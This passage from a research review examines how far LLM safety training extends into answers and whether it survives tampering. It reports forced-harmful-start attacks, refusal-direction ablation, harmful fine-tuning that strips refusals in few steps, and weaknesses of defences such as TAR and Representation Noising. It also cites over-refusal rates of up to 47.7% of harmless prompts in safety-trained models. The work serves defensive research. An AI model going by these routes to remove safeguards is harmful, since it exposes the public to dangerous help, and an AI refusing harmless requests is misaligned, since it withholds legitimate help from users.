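The version trained on starts of up to 100 tokens also resisted other attacks better. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for automatically optimised jailbreak text, and from 82.5% to 53.5% for requests disguised as code. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate on AlpacaEval falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Extra safety training alone does not explain the resistance to forced starts. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same model trained on the same requests. The version trained with plain refusals continued a 25-token harmful start 75.3% of the time, while the version trained with recovery examples did so 3.8% of the time.

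They also placed a harmful passage partway through a refusal. The recovery-trained model continued a 25-token passage 18.4% of the time and a 100-token passage 34.3% of the time, so its training to recover from harmful openings only partly carried over to harmful text later in an answer. They then trained another version on harmful passages inserted at many points in refusals, choosing for each example the point where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. This reduced the rates to 2.7% and 5.9%, and the new version resisted forced starts about as well as the recovery-trained model. The number of protected tokens therefore doesn't fully describe how deep a model's safety is, because a model can recover well from one kind of harmful text and poorly from another at a similar position.

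### Why safety training concentrates on early tokens

Lyu and colleagues argue that later tokens in a refusal give the model little to learn, because once an answer begins with "I cannot", the base model can already predict much of what follows. For a choice between two outcomes, the size of the gradient is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The gradient is 0.8 when p is 0.2 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so in this example the unexpected opening produces a signal 80 times as strong as the predictable continuation.

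Their theorem turns this into a general result. It assumes that, after some position in every training answer, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The gradient of a later prediction is then at most

C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's scores respond to its weights. For both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the theorem concludes that later predictions stay close to the base model's over a fixed number of updates, provided that the learning rate is small enough.

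Real models do not meet this assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value ε is 0.5 and √(2ε) is 1, so the bound no longer implies that later gradients are weaker. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and describe their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. The learning-rate condition also limits how far the weights can move in total, which by itself helps keep predictions close to the base model's. The theorem describes a plausible mechanism in an idealised case but does not prove that this mechanism explains released models.

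In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that safety is concentrated in the first words because early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive gradients from many parts of the loss. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they say dilutes the signal. On this account, safety training only partly changes the later part of an answer.

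The recovery examples are evidence that position is not the main obstacle. Llama-2-7B-Chat learned to begin a refusal as many as 100 tokens into an answer after training on only 256 requests. This result fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation better, because a refusal is very unexpected at that point and should produce a strong gradient regardless of its position.

Bach and colleagues looked for unfinished learning by counting base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. They counted about 45 at the first few positions in harmful contexts and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

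These counts don't clearly show that training was incomplete. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when safety training makes a refusal more likely, it must make other tokens less likely. Those tokens become base-favoured even if the training worked perfectly. The counts are highest at the start of the answer, where safety training has the greatest effect. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the aligned model from a different release, Llama 3.

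The intervention by Bach and colleagues is more persuasive. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned model did, in proportion to the difference. When the first four tokens of an answer were forced, harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while the score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%. Exaggerating what safety training changed can therefore protect later parts of an answer, regardless of why the original change was small.

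To avoid running two models at once, they built the same idea into training. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose score for each token is

1.2 × (aligned model's score) − 0.2 × (base model's score)

If the aligned model gives a token a score of 1 and the base model gives it 2, the teacher's score is 0.8. A second loss term penalises large scores for the 100 tokens the base model favours most in harmful contexts.

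### Reasoning about safety, or deciding early

Training a model to reason about safety before it answers can also change later tokens. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for assessing the request in writing, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful advice. KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the output on safety prompts but remained low on general prompts.

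The method made a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 resist 98.4% of the jailbreaks in one test, up from 53.2%. However, without special training on harmless prompts, the model refused an average of 47.7% of harmless prompts across three benchmarks, up from 4.7%. Adding this training reduced the refusal rate to 22.3% and kept most of the gain in safety.

Sustained divergence from the base model is limited evidence of deep safety in a reasoning model. A model that has learned to write a safety assessment will diverge over many tokens, whether or not the assessment controls the answer. For example, when Bach and colleagues forced Qwen3-8B to start harmfully, it reasoned about safety in 145 of 384 answers, but 136 of those were still harmful. After their training, it reasoned about safety in 231 answers, and only 35 of those were harmful.

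Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, take the opposite approach and exploit the importance of early tokens. Their model first describes the user's intent, then states whether it will comply or refuse, and then replies. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision is correct for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless, so training needs no separate judge of the reply.

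Across five sets of conversations that build up to a harmful request, this method raised the share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 59.9% to 90.4%. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%. To isolate the effect of training, Ma and colleagues compared the model with an untrained copy that followed the same instructions. The two models diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the difference then faded, so the training had mainly changed what came before the reply.

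Replacing the decision changed the reply that followed. With a forced decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely. With a forced decision to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer, so training had also made the reply itself safer. This extra protection weakened when the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful reply after a decision to refuse. The trained Llama model lost its safety gradually as the supplied text grew longer, while the trained Qwen3 model soon did little better than its untrained copy.

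### Whether greater token depth makes refusal last

Most of this evidence, including the gains that Lyu, Ma, Sun and their colleagues report, concerns prompts and forced text, so it does not show that refusal will survive new training. Fine-tuning models that have already learned to recover gives better evidence on durability. Qi and colleagues did this with their recovery-trained version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the same datasets as before and no warm-up. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers afterwards.

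| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Total obedience | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| Backdoor, with its trigger | 90.9 | 80.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The recovery-trained model kept much more of its tendency to refuse after fine-tuning on harmless data, but after fine-tuning on harmful data it still gave harmful answers more than half the time. One likely reason is that harmful examples contain complete answers, so they also train the model to continue past the point where it had learned to stop.

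Bach and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on harmless data, using LoRA and the Dolly instruction dataset. They label the result a rejection rate in their table but treat lower values as better, so it appears to measure how often the model complies with harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmful after forced start, original | Harmful after forced start, their method | Harmful after fine-tuning, original | Harmful after fine-tuning, their method |
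|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 |

The two kinds of resistance improved together. Llama-2 gained the most proportionally on both measures, and Qwen-2.5 gained the least. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but one would expect this pattern if token depth helped refusal last. Recovery examples also lowered Llama-2's figure after fine-tuning to 4.4%, the same as with the newer method.

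Neither study isolates token depth as the cause, because the improved models had also received more safety training than the originals. *LoX* found that refusal lasted better in a model trained on more alignment data. None of these studies fine-tuned a version that had received the same amount of extra training on plain refusals. Lyu and colleagues built such a version but used it only to test forced text. Qi and colleagues varied the length of the harmful starts in training but did not fine-tune those models to test whether longer starts made refusal last better.

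Training for greater token depth clearly helps models resist forced starts, and it probably helps refusal survive harmless fine-tuning. It protects only modestly against harmful fine-tuning, so resisting that still requires training designed specifically for tamper resistance.

### Token depth and layer depth

No study discussed so far has tested whether safety that extends further into an answer also involves different layers. Qi and colleagues note that safety may have several kinds of depth, but their experiments measure only positions in the answer. The usual measurement of how much fine-tuning changes each layer does not resolve this, because every layer processes both early and late tokens.

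Li and Harris came closest, although they studied layer skipping, not token depth. Their model regained most of its safety when the upper layers ran only on the prompt, so those layers contributed to refusal mostly before the first token of the answer. It is unknown whether recovery training makes the same layers more important later in the answer.

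## Training meant to make refusal harder to remove

Training on recovery examples protects refusal only modestly against harmful fine-tuning, and layer freezing works only if whoever trains the model next agrees to use it. A developer who releases a model's weights cannot count on that agreement, because the developer acts only once, before release, and anyone who downloads the weights can then choose the data, settings and length of further training.

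Researchers have tried to make refusal harder to remove by spreading it over more of the network, making it withstand changes to the weights, and removing the harmful knowledge that refusal is meant to withhold. If layer depth explained durability, the methods that last longest should also be the ones that move refusal to different layers, but hardly any of the studies checked whether it had moved.

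### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Removing a small share of a model's neurons can destroy its refusals. The method that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko propose in *Addition by Subtraction* switches those neurons off during training, so that the rest of the model has to learn to refuse without them. It has four steps:

1. Give an aligned model pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and find the 1% of MLP neurons in each layer whose activity differs most. Switch these off and repeat, for five rounds in all.
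2. Restore the model, freeze the neurons found, and switch off only the highest-scoring ones. Train the rest with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, plus 1,000 harmless examples.
3. At regular intervals, switch off the next batch, until all of them are off.
4. Switch them all back on.

The finished model has both its original safety neurons and the parts that learned to replace them. The order in which neurons are switched off during training matters, because switching them all off at once damages the model and leaves few refusals to reinforce. Starting with the least important neurons would leave refusal intact, so the model would have little to learn.

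Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then tried to disable refusal in the finished models. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for specific, convincing harmful help. Each cell shows the score without their training, then the score with it.

| Model | Same neuron search, repeated | Different neuron search | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
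| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Tripling the number of search rounds raised the trained models' scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The training had small side effects. No model lost more than 3.7 points on any of five tests of general ability, and none refused more than 4% of 100 harmless prompts. The harmless-prompt test was fairly easy, though, because the training data included 150 other prompts from the same benchmark.

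Part of the gain came from more safety training. In Gemma-2-2B, DPO on the same data with no neurons switched off lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50, and switching off the safety neurons lowered it to 0.23. The extra preference training therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement, and switching off the safety neurons in particular accounts for most of the rest.

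There is no evidence that refusal moved to other layers. The search takes the same share of neurons from every layer, so the replacements could sit right beside the originals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not measure where the replacements were or how widely refusal had spread. One of their controls did vary which layers could change. They normally keep the first and last layers fixed, and letting those layers train as well left the score at 0.23. (Random-depth safety training does teach refusal at several depths, but only in looped models.)

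The study also does not cover harmful fine-tuning. A second set of safety neurons helps when someone removes the first set, but fine-tuning can change both sets at once.

### Tolerating random changes to the weights

A developer can also look for weights that can shift a little without much loss of refusal. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, do this with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient without backpropagation. They pick a random direction v, shift the weights θ slightly along it and then against it, and compare the two losses:

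estimated gradient = [loss(θ + βv) − loss(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

β sets how far the weights are shifted along the random direction v. If β is 0.01 and the loss is 0.52 after a shift along v and 0.48 after an equal shift the other way, the slope along v is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, and the update moves the weights against v. Such updates, averaged over many random directions, lower the mean loss near the current weights, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss at a single point.

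The quantity they want to reduce is

robustness gap = average loss after a random shift − loss before it

Two models might both have a safety loss of 0.10. If random shifts raise it to 0.15 in one and 0.40 in the other, the first model is more robust because its gap is 0.05 rather than 0.30. Liu and colleagues prove that one small zeroth-order step narrows the gap on average. The proof assumes that ordinary training has already brought the gradient to exactly zero, which is unlikely after the 100 steps they used.

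Their method does use layer depth. After ordinary training, they disturb one layer at a time, by adding random noise or quantizing it, and record how much the safety loss rises. They then apply zeroth-order updates only to the most sensitive layers. The table shows harmful compliance on HarmBench for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Disturbance | Original model | After ordinary safety training | Then zeroth-order, all layers | Then zeroth-order, sensitive layers |
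|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 6.7 | – | 7.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and internal states | 25.7 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Strong weight noise | 16.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Ordinary safety training achieved most of the improvement. Choosing sensitive layers helped a little in two of the three disturbed cases, but with 4-bit weights it lost the benefit that came from updating every layer. The type of update seems to matter, since ten zeroth-order steps after 100 ordinary ones gave lower average harmful compliance than 110 ordinary steps under every disturbance tested.

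The sensitive layers often differed from the ones SNIP and Wanda scores rank as most important for safety. A layer can therefore matter for refusal without being the one where a disturbance does the most harm. Liu and colleagues don't show that refusal moved to a different depth, and their main experiments cover noise and quantization, not later fine-tuning.

Tolerance to random weight changes is weak evidence that refusal will survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning isn't random. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.00001 with the direction of harmful training, so random changes almost never test that direction.

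### Simulating later fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a training method that includes simulated harmful fine-tuning in its loss. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out its objective. At each step the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, then uses the DPO loss to measure how strongly the copy still prefers refusals. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do better:

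loss = average DPO loss after simulated fine-tuning + λ × (loss on harmless text + ‖h − h₀‖²)

The part in brackets protects general ability by penalising the model for poor predictions on harmless text and for moving the residual stream h away from its value h₀ in the starting model.

Suppose two sets of weights both refuse 95% of harmful prompts, but after the simulated fine-tuning one still refuses 70% and the other 10%. An ordinary safety loss would be about the same for both, while TAR's loss would be much lower for the first. This difference doesn't depend on where in the model the surviving refusals come from, so TAR's success would not be evidence that refusal lasts better at any particular layer depth.

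The obvious weakness is that the simulation is short. Kuo and colleagues simulated only 4 to 16 steps when they trained their own TAR models, while someone with the released weights can train for thousands of steps.

Some defences are designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model rather than to block it. One, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradients on harmful and ordinary data point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step that improves harmful answers then makes ordinary answers worse.

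### Erasing harmful representations

An older method, Representation Noising (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), tries to leave harmful fine-tuning nothing to build on. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe its loss in this form:

loss = alignment loss − β × loss on harmful answers + α × distance of harmful states from noise

The first term keeps the model safe and useful. The second rewards it for predicting harmful answers badly. The third pushes its internal states on harmful answers towards random noise, so they carry little usable information.

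The method acts across the model's layers, which makes it the proposal most directly related to layer depth. If training scrambled only the upper layers, the lower ones would still hold the information, and fine-tuning could train the upper layers to use it again. However, covering many layers is different from moving refusal to a particular depth. The loss also makes harmful answers less likely, so a gain in durability would not by itself show that the number of layers was responsible.

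Neither this method nor TAR did well when other researchers tested it. Zloczower and colleagues report that Qi, Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data could overturn the original conclusions about both methods.

### TamperBench

Developers of defences usually choose their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test 21 models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two use harmless fine-tuning, six use harmful fine-tuning, and one disturbs the model's internal states while it runs.

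For each combination of model and type of tampering, they tried 40 groups of settings. They kept the group with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that made the model lose no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, full fine-tuning on harmful data cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model that weak may comply with every request but give little useful help.

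All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests with one kind of harmful fine-tuning, where a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93.

Of the five published defences, only TAR kept a substantial share of refusals after malicious tampering. Its model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model and 9% to 13% for the other four. Its worst-case score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before tampering, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap arose because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter, but marking the answers by their content raised its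 accuracy only to 24%.

Some of TAR's lower harmfulness could therefore come from weaker answers. The limit on lost ability doesn't correct for this, because it compares each model with its own starting point. The higher refusal rate is better evidence that TAR made refusal last longer, though few developers would accept a model weakened this much.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a dash where the text of their paper does not give a number.

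| Defence | What the training does | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.85 | About 0.45 |
| TAR | Rewards refusal after simulated fine-tuning | 0.79 | – |
| Booster | Limits how much one simulated harmful step helps | Within 0.04 of undefended | Lower by 0.14 |
| CRL | Reshapes internal states to disrupt harmful answers | Within 0.04 of undefended | – |
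| RSN-Tune | Trains selected safety neurons | Within 0.04 of undefended | – |
| SDD | Answers harmful prompts with unrelated harmless text | Within 0.04 of undefended | – |
| T-Vaccine | Preserves refusals while disturbing selected layers | 0.70 or higher | 0.07–0.09 |
| CTRL | Trains on rewritten answers | 0.70 or higher | 0.07–0.09 |

TAR had no effect on the other two models tested, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL left the Llama models barely able to answer the MMLU-Pro questions. For CTRL, the training data or settings may be the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of datasets did similar damage.

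Two of these defences depend on where safety is located in the model. RSN-Tune comes from the study in which Zhao and colleagues identified safety neurons, and T-Vaccine disturbs the layers with the largest gradients on harmful data. Neither made refusal last without unacceptable drawbacks. Better ways of choosing the neurons or layers might help, but these results don't support the idea that targeting the right location is enough.

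The defences worked better against milder tampering. Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful, and searched for the best settings for two defences. Tuning Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuning a version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against full-strength harmful fine-tuning, no version of either defence scored below 0.82. These defences may therefore help against accidental contamination, as layer freezing did, but may not stop someone who sets out to remove refusal.

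### Several hundred steps

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement from the wider literature in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Harmful fine-tuning has repeatedly taken only dozens of steps to undo leading safety training or unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. Developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences have lasted only around several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Defences that held out through repeated fine-tuning usually removed much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Step counts are only a rough measure, because one step may process a few examples or many.

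Zloczower and colleagues argue that these defences fail because their developers train them against a limited attack. The training may cover only small shifts in the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection once later training goes further. They reviewed fifteen defences and tested six, which did not include TAR or Representation Noising. For each defence, they fine-tuned four models on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs across the six defences.

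All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, though even a tiny increase would count. StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. The best result came from VAA, a defence that trains a model to keep refusing when its weights shift and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. VAA kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, Zephyr-7B. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, so the defence had at least made the resulting model less useful.

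Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on harmful fine-tuning carried out before release, and they found no mention of tamper-resistant training for any of the ten, though developers may have done such work without describing it. Unlike most of the tests above, the gpt-oss test measured what the model could do once its safeguards were gone, rather than whether it kept refusing. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

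### Withholding the knowledge

Most of these defences protect the model's refusals but don't remove the knowledge needed to answer the refused requests. Kuo and colleagues found that models trained with TAR or SEAM could still produce harmful answers without any further fine-tuning.

A developer can instead filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns the subject. Someone who wants harmful help must then teach it to the model, which takes much more training than making the model willing to answer.

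*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering text on dual-use biology, which could serve either research or weapons, out of the training data. The filtered models did poorly on proxy questions about biological threats, but their general abilities were unaffected. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

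By contrast, ten harmful examples can be enough to remove most refusals from an ordinary model. That result measures whether a model complies with requests, while the filtering result measures whether it can answer correctly. A filtered model might comply with every request and still be of little use for building a weapon. Its resistance is therefore not evidence of how durable refusal is, and it cannot depend on which layers carry refusal, because fine-tuning has to supply information that is missing from the whole model.

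Bengio and colleagues estimate that filtering training data is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, but warn that it may remove beneficial abilities too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, needing orders of magnitude more computation to undo than defences added later. The models in that study had 35 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on data with viral proteins removed. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others, and the effect was stronger in the larger models.

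Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can keep a model from learning a whole scientific field, but has not produced durable safeguards for narrower scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity and refusing harmful requests. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. A model would still need to refuse harmful requests that take little specialised knowledge, such as a request for a threatening message.

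The filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* still answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a text containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal states on harmful subjects, helped prevent this, but fine-tuning could undo its effect.

Even safeguards that withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps may be only a small obstacle in practice. Casper and colleagues estimate that running that many steps could take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be harder, but nobody yet knows how much of a barrier that would be.
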